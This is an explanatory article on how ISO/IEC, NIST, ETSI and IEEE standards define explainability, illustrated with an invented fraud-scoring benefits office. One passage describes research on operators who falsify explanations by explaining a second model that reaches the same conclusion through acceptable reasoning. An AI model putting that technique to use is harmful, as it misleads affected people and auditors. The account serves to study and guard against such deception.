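# Explainability of AI systems: what the standards define, what counts as an explanation, and whether governments should have to give one

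## AI results, models and technical standards: the background

Explainability is, loosely, the property of an AI system that lets people find out why it produced a particular result. Stricter definitions vary between standards. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, defines an explainable system as one that can express the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand.

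People want explanations of AI systems for different reasons. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification on explainability, gives examples: developers look for bugs, users have to judge how far to rely on a system, and service providers may need to show that they comply with the law. ISO/IEC also acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, because people discuss much the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and transparency. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) has an appendix table just for definitions of explainability and interpretability. Interpretability, in its narrow sense, is how far a person can follow a model's inner workings. Transparency means that appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned, which can include basic facts such as where the data came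 from.

### AI systems, models and results

An AI system is an engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for goals that people have set. This is close to the wording in ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), and it covers both spam filters and chatbots. The definition doesn't specify how much the system must do without human help, so an office where a clerk reads a computer's score and then makes her own decision is still using an AI system.

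The core of the system is a model. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, which is broad enough to include a globe. In most current AI, the model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Loterre's *parameter* entry reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of a parameter as an internal variable of a model that affects how it computes its outputs. In machine learning, a computer rather than a person sets these numbers, adjusting them until the model's outputs fit a body of training data or earn more of some reward, as ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) describes.

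The model receives its input as features. A feature is a measurable property of the thing being assessed, such as the floor area of a flat, and the model has no other information about the flat than its features. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes that a feature need not correspond to anything the user entered, since several layers of processing can lie in between. For example, someone may enter twelve monthly pay figures, while the model receives only a yes or no value for whether their income changed recently. An explanation in terms of features can therefore mention something the person never entered.

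The result is the system's output, such as a score, a class, a text or a decision. The standards use more specific terms, but not consistently. ISO/IEC 22989 calls the primary output a "prediction", even when it has nothing to do with the future, as in translating a text or diagnosing a past power failure. A decision may follow as an additional output. A March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) instead uses "decision" for whatever the system produces in fulfilling its task, including a sentence or an image. The same subcommittee prepared both documents. "Result" is the safer word because it doesn't depend on either definition. None of these terms implies that a machine deliberates, and the introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 disclaims any intention to anthropomorphize AI systems.

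### Open to inspection, and still unreadable

People call a system a "black box" for two unrelated reasons, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 has a separate term for each. A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs, as when a company keeps its model on its own servers and sends back only scores. An opaque box is a model whose criteria and decision process are not held in an intelligible form, so gaining access to the model does not make it any less opaque.

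A large neural network usually stays opaque even when its developer publishes every parameter. According to a note in the ISO/IEC draft specification, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision process. In *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretable machine learning, Molnar (2025) explains that the network passes the input through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned parameters called weights, applies a non-linear transformation, such as setting every negative number to zero, and passes the result to the next layer. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar sees no chance of a human following the exact mapping from input to prediction.

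A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about eleven and a half days to do a million. They would then have the same result as the computer, but still not know the reason for it.

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because they have so many parameters, and partly because a single parameter often has no plain meaning. If a formula for rents adds 200 euros for a balcony, the meaning of the parameter 200 is clear. But a weight deep inside a network multiplies a quantity that earlier layers have mixed together from many inputs, and often no ordinary word describes the mixture.

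A model can also be simple but secret, as when a company withholds a three-line rule that would be easy to understand if published. An order to publish a model is therefore different from an order to explain its results. Publication may be enough for an expert who wants to test the model, but it may not help the person whose application the model scored understand the result.

### Local and global, post hoc and readable as built

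A local explanation covers one output of a model, while a global explanation covers how the model produces its outputs in general. For a model that estimates monthly rents, a local explanation might be that the estimate for one flat is low because the building has no lift. A global explanation might rank the features by how much they affect the estimates, with floor area first and lifts far down the list.

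A good global explanation can be nearly useless for a single case. Suppose one flat in a thousand has flood damage, and the model halves its estimate for that flat. Flood damage will rank near the bottom by average effect, yet it largely determines the estimate for that flat. The owner needs the local explanation, but an auditor checking whether the model treats a whole district fairly would learn very little from it. As an intermediate option, Molnar points out that applying a global method to a subset of the data, such as the flats in that district, gives a "regional" explanation.

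Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training. One widely used method is permutation feature importance. To test whether a model that predicts rents relies on floor area, an analyst takes a sample of flats whose true rents are known, shuffles the floor areas among them, and runs the model again. If its errors grow a lot, the model was relying on floor area. The analyst only has to run the model, so the method also works when the model's internals are hidden.

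A model that is readable as built, a property ISO/IEC's draft calls intrinsic interpretability, doesn't need this extra step. A small decision tree for predicting rent is a textbook example. Its questions might include whether the flat is larger than 60 square metres and whether it is in the centre, and each answer leads to another question or to a predicted rent. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one flat takes through it is a local one. To build a readable model, the developer has to restrict training to forms simple enough to read, and a less restricted model may predict better.

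Zschech and colleagues present the two approaches as contrasting paradigms, and the contrast is partly justified for consequential decisions. A readable model often shows faithfully how it reached a result, but a post hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what actually produced the result. Molnar is wary of LIME and SHAP in particular, two popular methods that divide a prediction into contributions from individual features. Because they are a kind of model on top of the model, they may be less suitable for justifying high-stakes results. Molnar does not doubt every post hoc method, since some just change an input and report what the model then returns, which does reflect the model's raw predictions.

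In practice, the distinction between interpretable models and post hoc explanation is not sharp. A regression formula with a few terms is readable as a whole, but one with hundreds can only be read piece by piece. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, if any. Post hoc analysis can also be applied to interpretable models. In a linear model, multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting its average effect gives the Shapley values, which SHAP computes and textbooks usually class under post hoc methods.

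### ISO, IEC and the force of a voluntary standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an independent, non-governmental organization based in Geneva. It dates from 1947 and brings together experts from more than 170 countries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1* page. National standards bodies belong to both ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and help draft standards through technical committees. The two organizations share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 deals with AI.

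SC 42 held its first meeting in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists a programme that runs from basic terminology and data to trustworthiness, testing and governance. The subcommittee also advises other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, and ISO's liaison list includes the committees for nuclear instrumentation, radiotherapy equipment and lifts. The European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International also have liaison status. The work is slow. SC 42 agreed in October 2020 to ballot a project on explainability, and TS 6254, the document on that subject, appeared in September 2025.

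ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary standard. It is meant to establish terminology for AI and describe concepts in the field, so that writers of other standards, and parties who need to communicate, can use the same words. It also helps buyers compare products on properties such as reliability or privacy, which is hard if every vendor defines them differently. Other standards reuse its wording. ISO/IEC TS 6254, for example, copies its definition of "AI system" and names the source. When TS 6254 alters a borrowed definition, it records the change, even one as small as replacing "stakeholders' expectations" with "stakeholder expectations" in a definition taken from another document. TS 6254 could also define terms itself, and it does so for explainability.

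Unlike many standards, ISO/IEC 22989 is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's entry *ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022). Its text dates from July 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. An amendment on generative AI, which produces text or images, is being prepared. The enquiry on the draft closed in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the European catalogue gives March 2027 as the publication date.

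None of these documents is binding on its own. ISO (2019), in guidance on legal statements, describes its standards as voluntary and says that legislation always takes precedence over them. A standard becomes mandatory when a rule, directive or contract refers to it, sometimes with no change to its text, as IACET (2026) explains. US federal and state agencies have made tens of thousands of provisions from voluntary codes and standards binding by reference, according to the Penn Program on Regulation (2022). ANSI's *ISO IBR Standards* page lists ISO/IEC 17025, on the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, among the ISO standards that federal regulations incorporate.

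Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 22989 in a weaker sense. In June 2023 the European standards body CEN approved it as a European Standard without modification. National standards bodies from Austria to the United Kingdom then had until the end of that year to give it national status and withdraw conflicting standards (ISO/IEC, 2023, European edition). That obligation applies to the standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore the vocabulary.

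A definition is more likely to become binding through a contract. The Penn Program on Regulation notes that businesses commonly use voluntary standards to define performance. A city buying software could likewise require the product to be explainable as ISO/IEC 22989 defines the word. That clause would oblige the supplier to provide only what the definition covers.

### A benefits office and its fraud scores

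In this invented example, a benefits office uses software to score applicants for fraud review. The model has two yes-or-no input features, which record whether the applicant's income changed recently and whether the applicant's address has a mismatch. A higher score means a stronger signal for review, and a score of 0.50 or more triggers a review.

| Recent income change | Address mismatch | Score | Review |
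|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |

Two yes-or-no facts combine in only four ways, so the table covers every input the model can receive. It doesn't show how the program arrives at the scores. The table would be the same whether the program looked them up in a list or calculated them from a formula.

Ms A has a recent income change and an address mismatch. Her score is 0.70, and the office opens a review, which is not yet a finding that she did anything wrong. She writes to ask why the office picked her.

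## Explainability in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a "property of an AI system", according to the wording given in Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*. A system has this property if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way humans can understand.

According to ITI (2022), a technology trade association that adopted the ISO definition for its own policy work, a note states that such an explanation is meant to answer the question "why" without arguing that the system took the best course of action. A system can therefore be explainable even if its decisions are badly wrong. For example, the explanation to Ms A could be that her income changed recently and her address doesn't match the office's records, whether or not those facts are good evidence of fraud. She may reply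 that a clerk's typing error caused the mismatch, in which case the explanation has helped her contest the review without defending it.

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), groups explainability with its other terms related to trustworthiness and has a separate clause, 5.15.6, on AI explainability.

### The definition phrase by phrase

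In ISO/IEC 22989, explainability is a property "of an AI system", so whether a system is explainable depends on what counts as part of it. The standard calls the parts AI components and defines one as a "functional element that constructs an AI system". A software module that writes explanations easily fits this definition if the supplier builds it into the product, but a printed manual hardly does, and a caseworker who phones Ms A doesn't. On a literal reading, an office whose program outputs only a number has a system that isn't explainable, even if the office has helpful staff and good leaflets.

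The verb "express" also suggests that the system itself must provide the explanation. Two neighbouring definitions don't require the system to provide information. Predictability, as Holistic AI quotes the standard, is a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", and transparency requires only that information "is made available", by anyone. The drafters could have written that explainability enables people to find out the important factors, but they wrote that the system expresses them.

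But the literal reading oddly favours a chatbot that produces fluent reasons over a short formula that anyone can read, although the formula leaves much less to explain. People also use "express" more loosely, as when they say that a formula expresses a relationship even though it doesn't generate an explanation. The loose reading is probably more sensible for buyers comparing products, but it needs some limit, because an engineer with enough time can find out something about the factors behind almost any system.

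The definition sets no threshold for "important". *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a credit system that explains a refused loan by showing how far debt and income were the most significant factors. This ranks the factors but doesn't determine where the list should stop. A model with 300 features may have two that matter a great deal and forty that each matter slightly but together outweigh those two.

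Whether a factor is important also depends on which result is being explained. For an applicant at the benefits office whose income changed recently but whose address matches, the income change raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30. It is important to the score but not to the decision, since the office opens no review at either figure. The definition refers only to "results", and in ISO/IEC 22989 a decision can follow the primary output as a further output, so calling the income change important or unimportant can be defended.

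The same phrase has a smaller gap. The definition refers to "important factors", without "the" or "all", so an explanation could meet it while leaving some of them out. Suppose the office writes to Ms A that it selected her because of her recent income change. This is true but incomplete, since the income change alone would have given her a score of 0.30 and no review. The letter would mislead her about her case without stating anything false.

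"Influencing" is a causal word in ordinary English, so the natural reading is that the factors must have affected the result, not just correlated with it. If people in shared housing often have address mismatches, their scores will tend to be higher. But the model has no feature for housing, so moving Ms A into her own flat would not by itself change her score. The causal claim is only about the model. Reporting that an income change raised a fraud score does not imply that income changes make people commit fraud.

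Unlike some others, however, the definition has no separate requirement of accuracy. Tamminen's 2022 thesis quotes a definition from the engineering association IEEE that requires the information to be "honest" and relevant to the causes of an action. *What is an intelligent system?* sets two tests for explanations: how easily users understand them, and their fidelity, meaning how precisely they describe the internal mechanisms that produced the result. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition explicitly includes understanding. Only the word "influencing" implies that an explanation must be true, and the definition doesn't require any description of internal mechanisms.

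Lastly, "humans" covers the engineer who built the model as well as Ms A. The standard has narrower terms for separate roles, including AI customers, AI subjects and relevant authorities. It also defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe that it affects them. The definition of explainability uses none of these terms, so a fraud model whose factors make sense only to data scientists would arguably qualify. The definition also requires only that humans "can" understand, so the supplier doesn't have to test real readers to show that any particular person did.

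The definition also doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether a system is explainable. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI auditor as an organization that assesses conformance to standards, policies or legal requirements, but an auditor needs criteria to assess against. The standard defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", but its definition of explainability lacks those words, although both terms belong to the same group. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reports that researchers have named the lack of a definitive, operational definition as one of the field's significant challenges. One proposal it describes is a definition with parameters, which would make aspects of explainability measurable.

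A buyer could set such parameters in a contract. The benefits office might require the software to list, for every review, each input that would have brought the score below 0.50 if it had been different. The list would have to be in a letter that nine out of ten applicants can understand. Ms A's letter would list both inputs, since her score would be 0.20 without the income change and 0.30 without the mismatch. This clause specifies the audience, the result and the meaning of "important". A supplier who promises only explainability "as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" does not commit to any of these.

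### How transparency differs

In ISO/IEC 22989, explainability concerns an AI system's results, while transparency concerns appropriate information about the system as a whole. The standard's notes list examples of this information, including performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and data-labelling procedures. The draft of TS 6254 repeats these examples.

Either property can exist without the other, so a buyer who needs both has to ask for both. The office could publish the training data, error rates and known weaknesses of a neural network, and Ms A would still not know what raised her score. Or the software could tell her the two factors while the office did not disclose who built the model or how often it is wrong. She would then know what to contest in her own file, but not whether the model is any good. *In Terms of Explainability* mentions the EU AI Act and an IEEE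 standard on transparency as places where demands for such properties appear.

Explainability also differs from transparency in requiring that humans can understand the factors. A 400-page technical file could therefore meet the transparency definition, provided the information is appropriate and the readers are the relevant ones. However, the transparency definition identifies its audience better, because "relevant stakeholders" can include someone in Ms A's position, whereas the "humans" in the explainability definition need not.

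Sources also differ on how the information must be provided. Holistic AI and Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* both give the standard's wording as "made available", but the draft of TS 6254, citing the same entry, gives it as "communicated to". In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), stakeholders "receive" the information. A score table on an obscure web page is available to Ms A, but nobody has communicated it to her, and she has not received it until she finds the page.

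A second note also limits transparency, stating that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. A fraud office could argue that publishing the table would not be "appropriate" because applicants might learn to avoid the combinations that trigger a review. The definition of explainability has no such exception, but the office hardly needs one, because software that shows the factors only to caseworkers still expresses them to humans.

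### A printed table and a program that outputs only a score

Suppose that the office prints its four-row table of scores in a public leaflet. The software itself still outputs only "0.70, review".

The table meets most of the definition. It covers every input the model can receive, so the factors in it are the ones that influence the score. An ordinary reader can follow it, and Ms A can see that neither fact alone would have led to a review. The system is also predictable in the standard's sense, because she could have worked out her score before she applied. The office doesn't have to show that 0.50 is a sensible threshold, because the note excludes that question.

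Whether the system expresses anything remains open. The software is explainable if the leaflet counts as part of the system, or if "express" has its looser meaning. If the explanation has to be an output, the software isn't explainable, but adding one line of code to print the matching row of the table would make it explainable. Ms A could already read that row in the leaflet, so the change would only save her from having to find the leaflet. Such a small change is a poor basis for deciding whether a system is explainable, which is a good reason to prefer the looser reading.

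This table is helpful largely because it is simple, and not every readable rule is as helpful. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to learn the boundary y = x. In a benefits office, that could be the rule that an applicant's outgoings exceed her income. A person can grasp this in one phrase, but a standard tree compares only one input at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With 25 equal steps, the tree has 50 final rules and still misclassifies 1 per cent of applicants spread evenly over the square of possible incomes and outgoings. According to the paper, such rules are as informative to a human as the weights of a neural network.

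Printing all 50 rules would therefore show the applicant the influential factors, income and outgoings, without conveying the simple relationship between them. ISO/IEC 22989 requires only the factors. A supplier could fairly claim to meet the definition by saying "your income and your outgoings", even though the applicant would not learn that the decision depended on which was larger.

### An opaque model with an explanation tool

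Now suppose the office replaces the table with a large neural network that takes hundreds of features, and attaches a separate tool. For each review, the tool varies the applicant's data, reruns the network and lists the changes that lower the score most. Ms A gets a letter that names her income change and her address.

The network's opacity doesn't disqualify the system, because the definition concerns factors rather than inner workings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues defended this approach in a 2017 passage that *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) includes in its glossary. They argued that an AI system can be explained without knowing how bits flow through it, just as people can explain their actions without knowing the signals in their neurons. In their view, the law requires an account of how certain factors led to the outcome in a specific situation.

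It is harder to determine whether the explainability belongs to the AI system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that regulators treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system. Its designer would have to supply a rule that humans can interpret, which takes the same input as the AI system and outputs a prediction. On that view, the network alone is not explainable, but the network and the explanation system together are. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a supplier can call the explanation tool a component and sell the pair as one system. If an outside auditor brings the same tool, the case for calling it a component is much weaker, although the letters to applicants could be identical.

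A rule of this kind may also be inaccurate. For example, the rule "review everyone with an income change and an address mismatch" correctly predicts that Ms A will be reviewed, but the network may have flagged her mainly because of her district. In that case the rule gives the wrong reason for the review, and the letter fails the definition on the causal reading of "influencing". A post hoc tool will usually be wrong some of the time, and ISO/IEC 22989 sets no limit on how often it may be wrong before the system stops being explainable.

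### A fluent explanation that names the wrong factors

In the last case, the letter is clear and polite, and Ms A understands it perfectly, but it is false. According to the letter, the office selected her because she applied late in the month. The date of her application is not one of the model's two inputs.

This system fails the definition on any ordinary reading, because a factor that had no effect did not influence the result. The note doesn't change this, because an explanation doesn't have to defend the decision but still has to answer the question "why?" A supplier could argue that the definition doesn't include a word such as "true" or "honest", but the argument is weak, because a definition of a thermometer doesn't need to add that the temperature must be the real one.

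The practical problem is detecting the failure, though, and the definition doesn't help with that. Orange describes work by the researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan on how easily a malicious operator can falsify explanations. The operator builds a second model that reaches the same conclusion as the real one through acceptable reasoning, then explains the second model. Orange compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason but says it is because of their clothes. The person hears a plausible reason and cannot test it.

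Ms A is in the same position if she has only the letter. With the score table, she would see that the date plays no part. An auditor would see the same after changing the date, running the model again and getting 0.70 a second time. Both checks need information about the model or access to it, in addition to the explanation. That is a reason to want transparency even when the main concern is individual explanations.

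It is less clear whether a partly false letter meets the definition. If a letter names the income change, leaves out the address and falsely adds the date, it expresses one of the two factors that influenced the result. The definition gives no way to decide whether one is enough.

### The draft amendment on generative AI

The 2022 definition is still current, including in the European edition. The text of the amendment due in March 2027, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds terms to the lists for AI in general, machine learning, neural networks and natural language processing. It does not change the trustworthiness list, which includes explainability, or clause 5.15. As drafted, the amendment would therefore leave both the definition and clause 5.15.6 unchanged.

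The definition would then have to work for systems that generate text and images. Some of the draft's new terms suggest that the "factors" could include the prompt or the documents that a retrieval system adds to a language model's input. The new term "attention" could mislead readers. The draft defines attention, a mechanism inside many language models, as one for "weighting the importance" of different parts of the input, which sounds like the "important factors" in the definition of explainability. But a part of the input can get a large weight at one step inside a network and still have little effect on the final text.

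ISO and IEC instead addressed the meaning of explainability in separate documents. The AI Standards Hub held a workshop on early drafts of TS 6254 and the transparency taxonomy, where most of the discussion was about how to define "explainability" and "transparency". The participants produced revised definitions of both. TS 6254 now has its own definition of explainability, which refers to "a given human audience", while the ISO/IEC 22989 definition refers only to "humans".

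## Explainability in other standards

Three years after ISO/IEC 22989, the subcommittee that prepared it published a second definition, which shares little wording with the first. ISO/IEC TS 6254, from September 2025, defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". American and European bodies have written their own definitions. The definitions differ on who has to understand, on whether an explanation answers "why" or "how", and, most importantly for someone in Ms A's position, on whether the explanation has to be true.

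### An audience, and reasons instead of factors

Under TS 6254, a supplier can't call a system explainable without naming who is supposed to understand it. Plots of a neural network's internals might make a fraud model explainable to the engineer who debugs it, but not to Ms A. ISO/IEC argues that an explanation that refers to a system's inner workings is useful to a developer, who can modify the system, while an end user needs one that emphasizes things they can understand and control.

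TS 6254 also drops the verb "express", which had made it hard to say whether a printed score table counts. A note includes anything that enables people to interpret the system among explainability methods, and clause 5 covers some analysis and visualization methods as well as "explanations given by the system itself". The benefits office could therefore rely on its leaflet, even though the program prints only "0.70, review".

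"Behaviour" is broader than "results" because it covers any observable effect of the decision process, including a relationship among several decisions or a statistical property of all of them. Suppose the office reviews 6 per cent of applicants in one district and 2 per cent elsewhere. That difference is behaviour under TS 6254, even though no single result shows it. If the district's councillors are the audience, they should be able to find out why the rates differ. The reason might be that people there move house more often, so their addresses are more often out of date.

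The change from "factors" to "reasons" matters most. Clause 5 states that reasons are "rationales or justifications", and both words have special definitions.

### From factor to interpretation

TS 6254 defines an explanation through a chain of terms. The wording is the same in the published text and the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft.

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | A characteristic that the system considers and that can affect the decision | Ms A's recent income change |
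| Cause | Any circumstance that can lead to the decision | The combination of the income change and the address mismatch |
| Rationale | Information, or an analysis of it, on which the system bases the decision | The two facts together gave a score of 0.70 |
| Justification | Information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose the decision | Any grounds that would be enough for a review |
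| Explanation | A rationale or justification that someone or something has expressed in a way humans can understand | The letter to Ms A |
| Interpretation | A human's understanding of a rationale or justification | What Ms A understands from the letter, or from the score table |

In TS 6254, a cause can be something other than a factor, such as an interaction between factors or the presence of a criterion like the 0.50 threshold. The lowest score in the score table is 0.10. The income change alone adds 0.20 to it, and the mismatch alone adds 0.10. If the two effects simply added up, Ms A would score 0.40 and the office would not review her. She scores 0.70, so the other 0.30 comes from the interaction. A letter that lists the two factors would meet the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, but Ms A might wrongly conclude that each one counted against her separately.

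### Justifications that played no part in the decision

A rationale for a single decision has to identify causes that affected the decision process when the system made that decision. According to a note, a justification identifies relevant causes "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the decision. Since an explanation can express either a rationale or a justification, it can cite causes that had no effect on the decision and still count as an explanation.

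Suppose the office replaces its scores with two rules, which the program checks in order until one applies. The first rule selects anyone with an income change and an address mismatch. The second selects anyone who has moved three times in a year. Ms A meets both, so the program stops at the first rule and never checks the second. The office then tells her in a letter that it is reviewing her because she moved three times.

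Those moves would have been sufficient for a review, and she can understand the letter, so the letter is an explanation under TS 6254. But the moves did not influence the result, so the letter fails ISO/IEC 22989 on the natural reading of its definition. Relying on the letter, she might spend weeks collecting tenancy agreements to show that she moved only twice, and the review would go ahead anyway.

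TS 6254 rules out some false letters. If a letter gives the date of her application as the reason for a review, but no rule uses the date, then the date is neither a rationale nor sufficient grounds for the review. It is less clear whether an undeclared bank account that a caseworker finds later would count. Most people would call the account sufficient grounds for a review, but the program had no way to consider it. According to the note, a justification identifies causes. A cause must be able to lead to the decision, so the stricter reading, which excludes the bank account, fits the text better.

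A category for justifications is useful. One objective that ISO/IEC lists for people who use AI systems is being able to justify their actions to others. A doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness probably needs medical grounds for the diagnosis more than a list of the pixels that influenced a scan's score. Clause 6.1 allows an explanation for end users to favour comprehension and control "over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system".

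However, clause 5 also lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" as an objective, and a justification does not help meet that objective. An auditor who receives only justifications could approve a system that makes every decision on improper grounds, as long as proper grounds were also available each time.

The measures defined in the specification don't close this gap. Its thirty defined terms include behavioural accuracy but not faithfulness. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. An explanation can score perfectly on this measure and still give the wrong reason. If everyone with an address mismatch happened to live in shared housing, and nobody else did, a rule about shared housing would predict the reviews just as well as the true rule. The specification also defines simulatability, which is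 the ability of humans to apply the given criteria in their heads and obtain the output. Ms A can do that with the score table, but she could do it equally well with the false rule about housing.

ISO/IEC was aware that explanations can mislead, and the draft has an annex on concerns and limitations with headings on over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion". The distinction between rationale and justification is also useful to buyers. If a city's contract requires a "rationale" instead of an "explanation", the supplier has to report causes that affected the decision.

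### How and why at NIST

TS 6254 does not distinguish between explainability and interpretability, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in its best-known AI guidance, the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). There, explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability refers to the meaning of a system's output in the context of the purpose its designers gave it. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.

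NIST's terms nearly reverse some other uses. An explanation under ISO/IEC 22989 answers "why", which NIST assigns to interpretability. Interpretability in its narrow sense, which concerns a model's inner workings, is closer to what NIST calls explainability. A supplier could list the influential factors and call its product explainable under ISO/IEC 22989 without telling an American buyer anything about the mechanism.

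*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report published by NIST, makes the psychological case for NIST's distinction. It argues that people simultaneously form a detailed mental representation of how an output came about and a simple "gist" of what the output means for their goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

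For Ms A, an explanation in this sense would be that the program looked up the row for her two facts, read off 0.70 and compared it with 0.50. The interpretation would be that someone is going to check her file, and that nobody has yet found that she did anything wrong. She probably needs the interpretation first, but neither ISO definition clearly requires the office to give it to her. Broniatowski considers detailed explanations more suitable for technical staff, who know enough to use them for debugging, but also recommends tailoring the output to different types of user, because people differ in how well they can draw meaning from technical detail.

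The distinction between "how" and "why" is less clear than the framework makes it seem. NIST advises organizations to address risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. But when Broniatowski discusses why an algorithm classified a job candidate as "not eligible", the answer is an explanation, in terms of the algorithm's details. In ordinary English, "why did you pick me?" can be a request for the mechanism, the factors or the purpose. The parties to a contract that specifies only "why" or "how" could therefore disagree about what it requires.

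NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passage on explainability mentions none of these, so the instruction does not apply to it.

### NIST's requirement of accuracy

Two years before the framework, NIST had taken a firmer position on whether explanations should be true. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) proposed principles for systems that are meant, or required, to be explainable. The system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes ("explanation"), and the intended recipients should be able to understand them ("meaningful"). The explanations should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process ("explanation accuracy"). The system should operate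 only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output ("knowledge limits").

The report explains why accuracy needs its own principle. A system can meet the explanation principle with reasons that are wrong or unintelligible, since that principle sets no standard of quality. The meaningful principle requires the reasons to be intelligible, but they can still be wrong. Only explanation accuracy, in the report's words, "imposes veracity on a system's explanations". The letter about Ms A's three moves would satisfy the first two principles and fail this one.

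Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is correct. The program may wrongly select Ms A, who is honest, and still give a true account of why it selected her, or it may correctly select someone who is committing fraud and give a false account. According to Phillips and colleagues, researchers had established measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. An office that wanted to apply the principle in 2021 therefore had no agreed score for explanation accuracy to report.

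The principle doesn't require full detail. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor, who would describe a new finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. The report allows the simpler version to leave things out. It is harder to say when an omission makes an explanation inaccurate, as with the letter that mentions only Ms A's income change.

Knowledge limits concern the output as much as the explanation. If a user gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird instead of choosing a species. The benefits model has no such safeguard, so it would score an applicant even if their foreign pension resembled nothing in its training data. The score table would still show exactly how the model calculated that score.

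### Showing the working

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards organization, published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224) in 2025. The document quotes the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability but uses the word "explicability", on the grounds that "explainability" is not commonly accepted in British English. It calls the terms interchangeable, although their definitions differ. Explicability, which ETSI crudely summarizes as "show your working", is a property of an action, which people must be able to account for or understand.

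ETSI calls the documentation part of explainability "static explicability". The developer has to state the system's purpose, where its data comes from, what each source is for and who is liable for errors. A lay person should be able to reasonably understand the main data flows and processing steps. In ETSI's example, a camera identifies animals that cross a garden at night. A householder could understand what the training images are for, and could test the system by getting a dog to walk past.

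The other part is evidence from the running system. For events that the developer chooses to log, the record should include the time, the software versions, the hardware, and the data involved and its supply chain. ETSI doesn't require a detailed record of every decision, because that could overload the system. Part of the aim is to prevent AI components "from denying that they took part in an action", which presumably means preventing people from denying that a component was involved.

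Such a record could help Ms A in a way that a list of factors would not. She knows from the letter that her address doesn't match, and the log could show which database the address came from, which could help her trace the mismatch to the clerk's typing error. But a log of the data involved doesn't show which items mattered, and if the program read 300 fields, the log might list all 300.

ETSI also requires designers to publish the accuracy they expect, and recommends two measures, precision and recall. In its example, a program is given a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats, labels eight animals as dogs and is right about five. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. For the benefits office, precision would be the share of selected applicants who had committed fraud, and recall the share of all fraudulent applicants who were selected. Neither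 number explains Ms A's result, but low precision would be a good reason for her not to give it much weight.

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is closer to NIST's accuracy principle because its definition requires "honest" information. Honesty is a slightly weaker condition than accuracy, at least in ordinary English, because an office that believes a faulty tool's explanation can pass it on honestly.

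ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, classifies the information about an AI system that stakeholders may need, but doesn't set a test for explanations of individual results. TS 6254 excludes transparency from its concept of explainability. The published text of TS 6254, unlike the draft, marks the word "communicated" in the definition of transparency as a change from the ISO/IEC 22989 wording.

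### The European drafts

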